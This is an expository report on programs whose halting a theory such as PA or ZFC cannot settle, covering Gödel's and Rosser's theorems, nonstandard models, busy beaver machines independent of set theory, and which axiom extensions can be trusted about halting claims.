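# How to reason about programs whose halting the axioms cannot settle

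## Halting claims, axioms and independence

A program halts on a given input if it stops after finitely many steps. Otherwise it runs forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program halts on that input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose some program P could. Then a programmer could write a second program, D, that takes the text of any program Q and uses P to find out whether Q halts on its own text. D then runs forever if Q halts, and halts if Q runs forever. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so P cannot exist.

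That result concerns a method for all programs. For a particular program, there is often a proof from accepted axioms that it halts or that it runs forever. But whatever axioms one picks, some programs run forever and the axioms yield no proof either way. What a reasoner should conclude about such a program depends on exactly what the axioms fail to settle, so this report covers the logic first.

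### Three kinds of claim

One program takes a whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. From 6 it goes to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and stops after eight steps. "This program halts on 6" is a halting claim. Halting claims have the form "there is a step at which the program stops", which logicians call Σ1.

A never-halts claim (Π1) is a statement that a program runs forever on a given input. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, describes a program that tests 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts only if it finds an even number that is not the sum of two primes. The claim that it never halts is Goldbach's conjecture. Such a program can be very small. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) mentions a version with 25 states, complete with a computer-checked proof that the construction is right.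 (The states belong to a Turing machine, a bare model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. The number of states is the usual measure of its size.)

An always-halts claim (Π2) is a claim that a program halts on every input. For the halving-and-tripling program, it is the Collatz conjecture that for every starting number, there is a step at which the program reaches 1.

Running a program for long enough will confirm a true halting claim or refute a false never-halts claim. It may never settle an always-halts claim, whether the claim is true or false. However many inputs the program has halted on, more remain, and an input on which it loops looks just like one on which it is slow.

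### Theories, and what they prove about runs

A theory T is a set of axioms that a program can list, together with the rules of first-order logic. "First-order" means that "for all" and "there is" range over individual objects, such as numbers, not over collections of them. T proves a statement if finitely many applications of the rules lead from the axioms to the statement, and refutes it if T proves its negation. A statement is independent of T if T neither proves nor refutes it. T is consistent if it never both proves and refutes the same statement.

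The two most important theories here are Peano arithmetic (PA) and ZFC, the standard set theory. PA has a few axioms for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, which is that if a property holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, it holds of every number. PA has one induction axiom for each property that a formula in its language can express. ZFC is far stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* describes it as more than enough to derive all ordinary mathematics. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* notes that ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, proves exactly the same Turing machines to run forever as ZFC does, so the difference doesn't matter here.

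PA's language has no word for "program", but it has numbers, and a number can encode the text of a program or the full record of a run. *Incompleteness via the halting problem* (Avigad, 2005) builds on a formula for "s is a halting computation sequence for machine m on input x". T proves this formula whenever s is such a record and proves its negation whenever s is not. In either case, the proof is a routine line-by-line check of s.

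T therefore proves every true halting claim. Take the record 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Each entry comes from the one before by the program's rule, and the last is the stopping value. T can prove both facts, so the record of the finished run gives a proof that the program halts. *Generating a Theorem that is True but Unprovable* (2011), a UNC course handout, makes the same point by saying that one can simulate the machine until it halts. The proof may be too long for anyone to write down, but it exists, and PA is strong enough for it.

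A program that runs forever leaves no finished record, so a proof that it never halts has to come from somewhere else, often from induction. For example, suppose a program starts at 1, adds 2 at every step, and halts if it ever reaches 100. The number is odd at the start and stays odd, so PA proves in a few lines that the program never halts.

Avigad shows that such an argument does not always exist. Suppose that T is consistent and proves every true never-halts claim. Given any program and input, simulate the program while searching all proofs in T for one that the program never halts. One of the two searches must succeed, because either the program halts or T proves that it doesn't. The answer must also be right. If the program halts, T can prove this from the finished run, so a consistent T cannot also prove that the program never halts. The two searches together would therefore solve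 the halting problem, which is impossible.

The argument also gives a specific example. Let D be the machine that, on input x, searches for a proof in T that machine x does not halt on input x, and halts if it finds one. Suppose D is run on its own code number. If T proved that D runs forever on this input, D would find the proof and halt. T would then also prove that D halts, so T would be inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it has no proof that D runs forever on this input, and D runs forever because it never finds one.

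### Gödel's theorems and the proof-search machine

D is a version of a result Kurt Gödel found in 1931, before computers existed. His first incompleteness theorem, in the stronger form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, is that every consistent theory containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some statement of arithmetic neither proved nor refuted.

If T is consistent, it does not prove that D runs forever, but it could still prove, falsely, that D halts. This cannot happen if T is Σ1-sound, a stronger property which means that T proves no false halting claim. Gödel's original proof relied on an assumption of this sort. Rosser later strengthened the result by using a more complicated sentence, for which consistency alone is enough.

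A statement is independent only relative to a particular theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the incompleteness theorem as a proof that some truths cannot be proved in any theory, since any statement that one theory leaves open is provable in another, such as one that includes it as an axiom.

By Gödel's second theorem, if T is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than the first theorem needs, T cannot prove that it is consistent. A program can list every proof in T by listing the axioms and applying the rules mechanically. The proof-search machine of T does this and halts if it ever finds a contradiction, so it runs forever exactly if T is consistent. The statement that T is consistent, Con(T), is therefore the claim that this machine never halts, and by the second theorem T cannot prove this claim if it is true.

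People have built explicit machines that, as far as anyone can tell, run forever, but ZFC cannot prove that they do if ZFC is consistent. The one that Adam Yedidia and Aaronson published in 2016 has 7,910 states. Its behaviour depends on a statement about graphs rather than on a proof search, and according to the logician Harvey Friedman, ZFC cannot prove that statement. The smallest such machine now known, according to BusyBeaverWiki, is a 215-state proof-search machine for ZF that Vladimir Reshetnikov found on 21 October 2026. Researchers have settled the behaviour of every five-state machine, so the smallest machine that ZF leaves undecided has between 6 and 215 states, provided that ZF is sound about halting.

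If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con(PA), but Con(PA) is independent only if PA also fails to refute it. Cheng (2026) points out in *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* that the philosophers Lavinia Picollo and Daniel Waxman treat this second condition as a consequence of consistency. Consistency is not enough to guarantee it, though Σ1-soundness is. Hardly anyone doubts that PA is Σ1-sound, but this is an extra assumption. It matters here because an agent wants to know whether what a theory proves about halting is true.

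### How a consistent theory can be wrong about halting

If PA is consistent, then so is PA + not-Con(PA), the theory formed by adding the axiom that PA is inconsistent. Otherwise, PA would prove Con(PA), contradicting Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Yet the new theory proves that the machine searching for a contradiction in PA halts, although it never does if PA is consistent. Aaronson (2011) calls such theories "self-hating".

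We can use models to explain how the axioms of arithmetic can be consistent with a false claim that a program halts. A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms hold, and by another theorem of Gödel's, the completeness theorem, every consistent theory has one. PA + not-Con(PA) therefore has a model, and that model contains an object X that satisfies the formula for "encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA". X cannot be 0, 1, 2 or any other ordinary number, because PA proves that each of these encodes no such proof. So X must be an extra object in the model, larger than every ordinary number.

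A model with such extra "numbers" is nonstandard, and it contains many of them. PA proves that every number except 0 has a predecessor, so X − 1 is in the model too. It is also extra, since adding one to an ordinary number gives an ordinary number. The same holds for X − 2, X + 1 and X + X. According to Aaronson, one can keep asking questions about X indefinitely, such as whether it is bigger than 10 to the power 500,000 (it is), without reaching a contradiction.

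The real proof-search machine never halts, but in this model it halts at a step that comes after step 0, step 1 and every other ordinary step.

Induction does not rule this out. "Still running" holds at step 0, but in the model it does not pass from every step to the next, because the machine goes from running to halted at some extra step. Excluding the extra steps would require applying induction to the collection of ordinary numbers itself, and no formula in PA's language picks out exactly that collection in a nonstandard model. Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers* explains how second-order logic, which can refer to all collections of numbers, excludes the extras with a single axiom. However, no program can list everything that follows from second-order axioms, so they give an agent that works by finding proofs no general way to settle halting questions.

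Models also explain why T can prove that any halting program halts, but may be unable to prove that a program runs forever when it does. By the completeness theorem, T proves exactly the statements that hold in all its models. A program that halts at step 97 halts in every model, because every model contains 97. If a program runs forever, some model may still contain an extra step at which it "halts", and then T cannot prove that it runs forever.

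### Is there a fact of the matter?

Calling that halt false assumes that each program, on each input, either halts or runs forever, whether or not anyone can prove which. This assumption applies throughout what follows. Aaronson also makes it in Scientific American's *is mathematics like science pluralistic*, and calls himself an "arithmetical Platonist" for that reason. Most logicians seem to agree, at least about arithmetic.

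Some philosophers are pluralists about arithmetic. On Cheng's account, Picollo and Waxman hold that PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA) can each be true in its own language. The set theorist Joel David Hamkins is also a pluralist about arithmetical truth. *Satisfaction is not absolute* (Hamkins and Yang 2025) proves that two models of set theory can have the same natural numbers but differ on which sentences of arithmetic are true. The theorem alone does not threaten halting claims, because models with the same natural numbers also have the same finished runs. The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane makes a more limited proposal, that any Σ1-sound extension of present arithmetic would express a truth. Sharon Berry disputes this in *Σ01 soundness isn't enough* (2023). The proposal leaves no freedom over whether a given program halts on a given input, but it does leave some over whether a program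 halts on every input. In reply to the idea that such always-halts claims are open, Pruss (2025) imagines starting the program on input m on day m of an infinite future, and argues that there is surely a fact about whether all the runs end.

Pluralists about single programs usually want to accept every consistent theory, or every universe that satisfies one, but "T is consistent" is itself a never-halts claim. Paul Levy makes a related point in *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021): if the theory that all the universes are supposed to satisfy is inconsistent, there are no universes, and the multiverse is a "nulliverse". A pluralist can treat consistency as indeterminate too, but then it is unclear which theories the pluralism admits.

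### What an agent can do with an independent claim

Suppose an agent is reasoning about a program that either halts or does not, and the agent's theory T proves neither. The agent has three options.

It can leave the claim open. It then asserts only what T proves, including conditional results such as "if PA is consistent, this program runs forever", and keeps running the program in case the program halts. Leaving the claim open does not mean treating the two outcomes as equally likely.

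A reasoner can give a probability to a halting claim that the axioms cannot settle. This lets it bet, plan and weigh evidence such as a long run without a halt, but it needs some rule for setting the probability and updating it.

An agent can also settle the claim by adopting stronger axioms. ZF proves Con(PA) because it provides an infinite set that serves as a model of PA. An agent that accepts ZF may conclude that PA's proof-search machine never halts, but it then faces the same problem with ZF's own machine. And since PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent if PA is, the agent needs a better reason to choose its new axioms than that they have not led to a contradiction.

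## What independence shows about the program

If the claim that a program M halts is independent of T, then M runs forever. T proves every true halting claim, so if M halted, T would prove that it does, and the claim would not be independent.

The argument requires T to be consistent, which independence guarantees because an inconsistent theory proves every statement. The argument uses only one part of independence, that T cannot prove that M halts. If that holds, M runs forever, whether or not T can prove that it does.

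An agent that knew exactly what a consistent theory T proves about M could therefore work out what M does:

| What T proves | What M does | Extra assumption about T |
|---|---|---|
| M halts | halts | T is Σ1-sound |
| M runs forever | runs forever | none |
| neither | runs forever | none |

The extra assumption matters because a consistent theory can prove a false halting claim, as PA + not-Con(PA) does. The agent has to trust T more to believe its proof that a program halts than to draw a conclusion from the lack of any proof.

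The same reasoning applies to every conjecture equivalent to the claim that a particular program never halts. If Goldbach's conjecture were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and PA could verify this by checking every pair of smaller primes. So a proof that PA cannot refute Goldbach's conjecture would also prove the conjecture.

Always-halts claims are different because they can be independent whether they are true or false. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* mentions Goodstein's theorem, a true statement that is independent of PA. It amounts to the claim that a certain program, which generates a sequence of numbers and stops at 0, halts from every starting number. A false example comes from a program that ignores its input and runs PA's proof-search machine. If PA is Σ1-sound, this program halts on no input, but PA neither proves nor refutes that it halts on every input.

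### Why an agent can seldom use the inference

To use the inference, an agent has to know that T does not prove that M halts, and T cannot prove this if it is consistent. If T were inconsistent, it would prove every sentence, including that M halts. So if T does not prove some sentence, T is consistent. This reasoning is simple enough to formalize in T. If T proved "T does not prove that M halts", it would therefore prove Con(T), and by Gödel's second theorem it would be inconsistent.

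An agent that believes only what T proves will never recognise that any statement, about M or anything else, is independent of T. However long it searches T's proofs, it will learn only that it has found no proof so far.

The agent could move to a stronger theory S, such as T + Con(T), which may well prove that T has no proof that M halts. S also proves that if M halts, T proves that it halts, so S proves that M runs forever. The inference from independence therefore adds nothing to what S can already prove. The conclusion is as trustworthy as S, and the agent still has to decide whether to trust S.

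People who prove independence usually know what the program does before they finish the proof. To show that T cannot prove that M runs forever, they show that M running forever would imply Con(T). To show that T cannot prove that M halts, they argue that M runs forever and that T is Σ1-sound. Inferring from the independence that M runs forever is therefore circular.

The best-known other method of proving independence cannot show that a program's halting is independent of the axioms. Paul Cohen showed that ZFC cannot prove the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, by extending one model of set theory to another in which the hypothesis fails. The two models have the same whole numbers, so every program behaves the same way in both.

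The inference is useful mainly when the agent learns about the independence from someone else. If a reliable logician reports that ZFC has no proof that M halts, the agent can conclude, without seeing the argument, that M runs forever. But the logician must have relied on something beyond ZFC, and the agent is relying on it too.

### No program can list the independent cases

If T is Σ1-sound, no program can list all and only the programs whose halting T leaves open.

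Under that assumption, the programs that run forever are those that T proves run forever and those that T leaves open. A computer can list the provable cases by going through T's proofs. If it could also list all the independent cases, it could alternate between the two lists and so list every program that runs forever. It can also list the programs that halt, by running more and more programs side by side and printing each one when it stops. Waiting to see which list a given program appears on would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no computer can list all the independent cases.

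The same argument rules out a tester that always answers correctly with "halts", "T proves that it runs forever" or "independent of T". A program whose halting is independent of T also runs forever, so such a tester would solve the halting problem. A tester that sometimes answers "don't know" is easy to build.

A stronger theory can identify some of the cases that T leaves open, but never all of them. Nor can a program identify them all by changing theories as needed. Aaronson considers the possibility that for every number n, some extension of set theory settles whether each n-state machine halts. Even if such extensions exist, no program can find one for every n, because a computer could then use them to solve the halting problem.

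### A program that searches for proofs about itself

Let H be a program that goes through the proofs of T in order. If H finds a proof that H halts, it loops forever. If it finds a proof that H runs forever, it halts. (A standard construction gives a program access to its own text.)

A plausible argument about H leads to a contradiction. H would loop if it found a proof that it halts, and halt if it found a proof that it runs forever, so either proof would be wrong. H therefore finds neither and searches forever. But this argument is itself a proof that H runs forever, so H will eventually find it and halt.

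H's search does not cover this proof. The argument rules out both cases because the proof H found would be wrong, which assumes that T proves nothing false about H. Assuming Con(T) is enough. If H found a proof that it halts, T could also prove that H enters the loop and never leaves. If H found a proof that it runs forever and then halted, T could prove from the record of the run that H halted. In either case, T would prove a contradiction.

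The argument shows that if T is consistent, H runs forever. T can prove this conditional statement, but H's search will reach that proof and continue, because it is not a proof that H runs forever. To prove unconditionally that H runs forever, T would need to prove Con(T), which it cannot do if it is consistent. A person who believes that T is consistent can correctly conclude that H runs forever, and there is no paradox because they use an assumption that H's search leaves out.

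If we rewrite H to search the proofs of T + Con(T), the argument about the new program must assume that T + Con(T) is consistent, which the new search cannot prove either. Adding a single axiom for the consistency of the whole theory, including that axiom, does not help, because the resulting theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. H will soon find a proof of a false statement and act on it. Likewise, if a person's reasoning amounts to listing the theorems of some consistent theory, there is a version of H for that theory that the person cannot prove runs forever.

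H is essentially Rosser's 1936 sentence in the form of a program, which is why the argument needs only consistency and not Σ1-soundness.

### "Not yet proved" does not mean "independent"

When mathematicians have failed to prove that a program runs forever, there are three possibilities. It may halt after a very long time. It may run forever, with a proof from the usual axioms that nobody has found. Or it may run forever, with no proof of this from those axioms. Only the third case is independence, and years of failed attempts do not establish that it is the true one.

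The Riemann hypothesis, for example, says that the number of primes up to a given size stays very close to a standard estimate. It is true exactly when a certain inequality between whole numbers holds for every n. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) describes a 5,372-state machine that tests the inequality for one n after another and halts if it ever fails. BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* lists smaller versions, with 744 states in 2016, 120 in September 2026 and 95 in October 2026. As of October 2026, nobody knew whether these machines halt or whether ZFC could settle the question.

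On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. So the machines run forever. (Lean's rules are somewhat stronger than ZFC, so a Lean proof does not automatically give a ZFC proof, but ordinary number theory rarely needs the extra strength.)

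An agent that took 167 years without a proof as a sign of independence would have been right that the machine runs forever, but only by luck. The five-state machine that Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found in 1990 halts after 47,176,870 steps, but an agent that gave up after 40 million steps and called the case independent would have concluded by the same reasoning that it never halts.

Fermat's Last Theorem, like the Riemann hypothesis, has been linked to whether a particular machine halts. BusyBeaverWiki reports that James Randels's 1965 dissertation outlined a machine, with fewer than 400 states, that halts only if the theorem is false. Whether it halts was an open problem for nearly thirty years, until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem.

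Unlike what people have proved, independence from a fixed theory does not change with time. Aaronson remarked in 2016, in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, that once somebody proves Goldbach's conjecture, it will be equivalent to a one-state machine that loops forever. This is now true of the Riemann hypothesis. But if ZFC is consistent, it will never prove that its own proof-search machine is equivalent to a one-state loop.

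### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

An example of a machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle must include the machine's explicit rules. Aaronson points out that one could otherwise "define" a one-state machine that halts at once if set theory is inconsistent and runs forever if it is consistent. ZFC cannot prove which of two trivial machines fits this description, but it can settle whether either machine halts once that machine's rules are written down.

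The first explicit example seems to be the 340,943-state machine in Yedidia's (2015) thesis, *A relatively small turing machine whose behavior is independent of set theory*. The next year, Yedidia and Aaronson presented a machine that had 7,918 states when Aaronson announced it and 7,910 in the paper. Most of the saving came from changing how the machine stores its instructions. The smaller machine writes a compact program on its tape and interprets it, instead of using a separate block of states for every command. It needs only one interpreter, which takes 3,860 states.

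The machine tests Harvey Friedman's statement that every graph of a certain kind, built on finite sets of fractions, contains a certain pattern. For any choice of three whole numbers, the statement involves only finitely many fractions, so the machine can check the choices one by one and halt if the pattern is missing. According to Friedman, the statement is equivalent to the consistency of SRP, which is ZFC plus some axioms asserting that very large infinite sets exist. If ZFC proved that the machine runs forever, it would also prove that SRP is consistent, and hence that ZFC is consistent.

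To conclude that the machine runs forever, one has to assume that SRP is consistent, which is a stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC. Commenting on Aaronson's announcement, the mathematician Greg Kuperberg wrote that if a simulation of the machine ever stopped, it would be "the greatest theorem in all of human history", because ZFC could then prove that the machine halts, which was supposed to be impossible. Another commenter replied that a halt would show only that SRP is inconsistent, and Aaronson agreed. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Friedman has not published a proof of the independence result.

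Stefan O'Rear removed the reliance on SRP within two weeks. His machine searches directly for a contradiction in ZF without the axiom of regularity, which rules out, for example, sets that contain themselves. Leaving the axiom out makes the program simpler, and Ligocki and House explain why the machine still halts exactly if ZFC is inconsistent. Any proof of a contradiction in ZFC can be translated into one in ZF by reinterpreting every statement as being about a restricted collection of sets in which the axiom of choice holds. A similar translation removes the need for regularity. Con(ZFC) is therefore enough to conclude that O'Rear's machine runs forever.

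BusyBeaverWiki gives the later records, all for machines that halt only if set theory is inconsistent:

| States | Date | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,919 | 15 May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel |
| 643 | July 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 636 | 31 August 2024 | Rohan Ridenour |
| 588 | 12 July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 549 | 16 July 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
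| 432 | 19 August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 335 | 11 October 2026 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 254 | 13 October 2026 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 230 | 19 October 2026 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 215 | 21 October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

Ligocki warned that the machines down to 432 states could contain small bugs, since as far as he knew nobody had formally verified any of them. The last three machines come with computer-checked proofs written with the help of AI models. According to BusyBeaverWiki, Glazer has also checked the 215-state construction within Peano arithmetic (PA). So even an agent that accepts only PA can know that this machine runs forever if ZFC is consistent, although it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

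PA proves less than ZFC about which machines run forever, so the 215-state machine is also an example for PA, and it is the smallest one known. House has built a machine that searches for contradictions in PA, but it has 372 states. Stronger axioms also leave some machines unsettled. Adding an axiom about very large infinite sets to ZFC settles the 215-state machine but not House's 493-state machine from February 2026.

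These sizes are still far above five states, where the halting question is settled for every machine that starts on a blank tape. According to bbchallenge, the online collaboration that settled it, a five-state machine that starts on a blank tape and runs for more than 47,176,870 steps will never halt. An agent can therefore decide whether any five-state machine halts from a blank tape by running it for that many steps. The computer-checked proof uses Rocq, a system stronger than ZF, but according to BusyBeaverWiki the proof uses no techniques that ZF lacks.

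If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove any such cutoff for 215-state machines. Suppose it proved, for some number k, that every 215-state machine that halts does so within k steps. It could then prove that Reshetnikov's machine is still running after k steps and therefore never halts, which would prove Con(ZFC).

Nobody knows at what number of states, between 6 and 215, the axioms first fail to determine the cutoff. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that ZF cannot determine the cutoff for 20 states, nor PA the cutoff for 10. After others found six-state machines that run extraordinarily long before halting, he wrote in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should probably lower his guess. Some six-state machines remain undecided, and an agent that encounters one cannot tell whether its halting is independent of ZFC or just hard to settle.

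## Which stronger axioms can be trusted about halting

An agent whose theory cannot settle whether a program M halts can look for a stronger theory that does. One theory extends another if it proves everything that the other proves. The extensions of PA include ZFC, PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA). An agent cannot believe all of them, since some contradict each other, but it can learn from an extension without believing all its theorems. How much it has to assume depends on the kind of claim.

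### What each kind of claim requires

Proofs that a program never halts require the least trust in the axioms, which need only be consistent. Suppose an extension of PA proves that a program M runs forever. If M did halt, the record of its finished run would give a proof in the extension that M halts, so the extension would be inconsistent.

In *An Introduction to Gödel's Theorems*, Peter Smith calls this "a really rather remarkable observation", because it lets people use a theory they do not fully believe. An agent that doubts whether infinite sets exist can still accept ZFC's proof that a program runs forever, if it thinks ZFC is consistent. The result also holds for extensions of Q, a weak fragment of PA that has no induction axioms but still proves every true claim that a program halts.

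To trust the halting claims an extension proves, the agent needs the extension to be Σ1-sound, which means that every halting claim it proves is true. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (Salehi, 2022) uses an equivalent condition that is often easier to work with. A theory is Σ1-sound if and only if it is consistent with the set of all true never-halts claims.

If T proves that M halts but M never does, then T contradicts the true claim that M never halts. Conversely, suppose that T contradicts the true never-halts claims taken together. The proof of the contradiction uses only finitely many of them, so T proves that at least one of the machines they describe halts. T therefore proves that a single program halts, the one that runs all those machines side by side and stops when any of them does. That program never halts, so T is not Σ1-sound.

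If T proves that M halts within an explicit number of steps, such as a million, then T's consistency is enough to guarantee that the theorem is true. Checking the theorem is a finite calculation that can be formalized in T, so if the theorem were false, T would also prove its negation and be inconsistent.

*On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (Assadi and Salehi, 2020) shows that Σ1-soundness is also enough for always-halts claims. If T proves that a program halts on every input, it proves that the program halts on 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each of these is a halting claim, so if T is Σ1-sound, each is true, and the program halts on every input. No weaker condition is enough, because any halting claim can be turned into an always-halts claim about a program that ignores its input.

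| Kind of theorem | All T's theorems of this kind are true exactly if T is |
|---|---|
| M runs forever on a given input | consistent |
| M halts on a given input | Σ1-sound |
| M halts on every input | Σ1-sound |

A Σ1-sound T can still be wrong when it denies an always-halts claim. Consider PA plus the false axiom that some starting number gives a Goodstein sequence that never reaches 0. Goodstein sequences can take so long to reach 0 that PA could not prove they all do, even with every true never-halts claim added as an axiom. The false axiom is therefore consistent with PA and all those claims, so the theory meets Salehi's condition and is Σ1-sound. For each particular starting number, such as 5, the theory correctly proves that the sequence reaches 0. It is wrong only in also proving that an exception exists.

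Gödel's original proof ruled out theories like this one by assuming ω-consistency. A theory is ω-consistent if there is no property that it proves for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on while also proving that some number lacks it. Salehi shows that every ω-consistent theory is Σ1-sound, so ω-consistency is enough for all three kinds of claim in the table. But it is stronger than necessary, since PA plus the denial of Goodstein's theorem is Σ1-sound but not ω-consistent.

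### Could an agent tell that PA + not-Con(PA) is wrong?

If PA is consistent, an agent can trust PA + not-Con(PA) when it proves that a program never halts, but can't trust its extra axiom, the false claim that PA's proof-search machine halts. The theory also proves that it is inconsistent, because a contradiction in PA would be a contradiction in any extension of PA. Koskensilta (2006) notes in *extensions of PA that prove "false" statements*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, that a consistent theory that is not Σ1-sound may wrongly prove its own inconsistency.

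Running the machine will not expose the error. Suppose the agent runs PA's proof-search machine for a trillion steps and it does not halt. PA + not-Con(PA) already proves that it does not halt within a trillion steps, and proves the same for every other finite number of steps. The theory therefore agrees with every observation anyone could make, even though it also proves that the machine eventually halts. By contrast, a search through the proofs of an inconsistent theory will eventually find a contradiction.

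The agent can still reject PA + not-Con(PA) by reasoning about it, without assuming that PA is consistent, because the theory is not Σ1-sound in either case. If PA is consistent, the theory proves a false halting claim. If PA is inconsistent, the theory proves every sentence, including all the false halting claims.

The same argument applies to any theory that proves its own inconsistency. An agent can therefore search a theory's theorems for a statement that the theory is inconsistent, and stop trusting the theory about halting if it finds one. A theory T passes this test if T + Con(T) is consistent. *On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences* (2016) notes that this condition is strictly stronger than the consistency of T.

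But some theories pass the test and are still wrong about halting. If ZFC is consistent, PA + not-Con(ZFC) is one of them. Its extra axiom is that ZFC's proof-search machine halts, which is false. Yet the theory does not prove its own inconsistency, since a contradiction in ZFC would not have to be a contradiction in PA. The agent can reject this theory only if it has a reason to believe ZFC is consistent.

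Mathematicians would probably reject both theories immediately. *The Consistency Hierarchy Thesis* (Meadows, 2025) gives ZFC + not-Con(ZFC) as a typical example of an unnatural theory, one that nobody would come up with while studying sets. Meadows also thinks there is good reason to call a theory defective if it has no model with the genuine natural numbers. Neither idea gives an agent a mechanical test. "Natural" has no precise definition, and an agent can know that every model of PA + not-Con(PA) has extra numbers only if it already knows that PA's machine never halts. The second standard is also stricter than halting claims require, because it rules out PA plus the denial of Goodstein's theorem, which proves no false halting claims.

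A theory that is wrong about one machine can also mislead an agent about others through conditional theorems. PA + not-Con(PA) proves that if PA's proof-search machine never halts, then the halving-and-tripling program never halts on 6. The proof is trivial because the theory proves that PA's machine halts, and a conditional with a false "if" part counts as true. An agent that knows that PA's machine never halts might combine this knowledge with the theorem and conclude that the program runs forever on 6, although it stops after eight steps.

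This cannot happen if T is Σ1-sound. Adding the true claim that the machine in the "if" part never halts then leaves T consistent, and a consistent theory proves only true never-halts claims. Assadi and Salehi find the same gap in a common argument that Gödel's unprovable sentences are true. The argument is that T proves such a sentence equivalent to Con(T), which is true if T is consistent. They show that if T is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, some of these sentences are false.

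### When two extensions disagree

Suppose A and B are consistent extensions of PA, and A proves that M halts while B proves that M runs forever. Then B is right, because a consistent extension of PA can prove that a machine runs forever only if it does. It follows that A is not Σ1-sound. This holds even if A is more natural or more widely accepted than B. For example, if ZFC proved that some machine halts and an artificial but consistent extension of PA proved that it runs forever, ZFC would be wrong.

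Suppose theory A proves that a program M halts and theory B proves that it never halts. An agent will often be unsure whether both theories are consistent. The disagreement shows that B is inconsistent or A is not Σ1-sound, so the agent has to stop assuming either that B is consistent or that A is Σ1-sound. Running M may help, because if M halts, B is inconsistent. But however long M runs without halting, the run refutes neither theory.

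PA + Con(PA) and PA + not-Con(PA) disagree in this way, but the agent doesn't need the general rule here. If PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent, then so is PA, which makes the axiom not-Con(PA) false. So an agent that accepts that PA + not-Con(PA) is consistent must reject what that theory proves about PA's machine, even if no other theory contradicts it.

For always-halts claims, the preference reverses and the agent has to assume more. Suppose A proves that a program halts on every input, and B proves that it runs forever on some input without naming the input. ZFC disagrees in this way with PA plus the denial of Goodstein's theorem. If both theories are Σ1-sound, A is right. If they are only consistent, either could be wrong. For example, PA + not-Con(PA) proves that a program that ignores its input and runs PA's proof-search machine halts on every input. If B names a particular input on which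 the program runs forever, this is a never-halts claim, and B's consistency is enough for B to be right.

Theories can contradict each other without disagreeing about whether any machine halts. Gödel and Cohen showed that if ZFC is consistent, it remains consistent with either the continuum hypothesis or its negation added. An agent can rely on both extensions for never-halts claims, even though at most one of them can be true of sets. It can also combine the never-halts claims they prove, since true claims cannot contradict each other.

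Set theorists have not had to settle disagreements about halting between the theories they take seriously. Meadows argues that natural extensions of ZFC must agree on a large class of statements, including all claims about halting. Two theories agree in this sense if neither proves what the other refutes, though the stronger one may prove more. Set theorists usually compare such theories by turning a model of one into a model of another with methods that leave the whole numbers unchanged, which explains the agreement. This is a pattern in the known cases, not a theorem about all extensions, because it depends on what counts as natural.

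### Axioms that state that a machine never halts

The most direct way to settle whether M halts is to add the axiom "M never halts". This axiom is consistent with PA exactly if M never halts, so the agent can't justify it just by saying that it seems consistent with arithmetic.

If PA is Σ1-sound, adding the axiom "M never halts" gives a consistent theory exactly when M never halts. If M halts, PA proves that it does, which contradicts the new axiom. If M never halts and the new theory were inconsistent, PA would prove that M halts, but a Σ1-sound theory proves no false halting claims. The same proof works for Q or any other Σ1-sound theory. It fails for PA + not-Con(PA), which proves that a machine searching for a contradiction in PA halts. This machine never halts, but adding that true statement as an axiom makes the theory inconsistent.

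So calling the axiom plausibly consistent gives the agent no reason to believe that M never halts, because whether the axiom is consistent and whether M never halts are the same question. Smith illustrates this with Goldbach's conjecture. Adding the conjecture to Q gives a theory with very simple axioms, but anyone who does not know whether the conjecture is true does not know whether the theory is consistent either.

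No general method can always judge consistency correctly. According to *1-Consistency and the Diamond* (Boolos, 1985), the set of sentences consistent with PA is Π1-complete, so a program can translate any question about whether a machine runs forever into a question about whether some sentence is consistent with PA. A program that always judged consistency with PA correctly would therefore solve the halting problem.

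Adding the axiom "M halts" to PA gives a consistent theory exactly if PA does not prove that M runs forever. If M's halting is independent of PA, the agent can consistently add either "M halts" or "M never halts", but only "M never halts" is true. So even a proof that PA plus "M halts" is consistent is no evidence that M halts.

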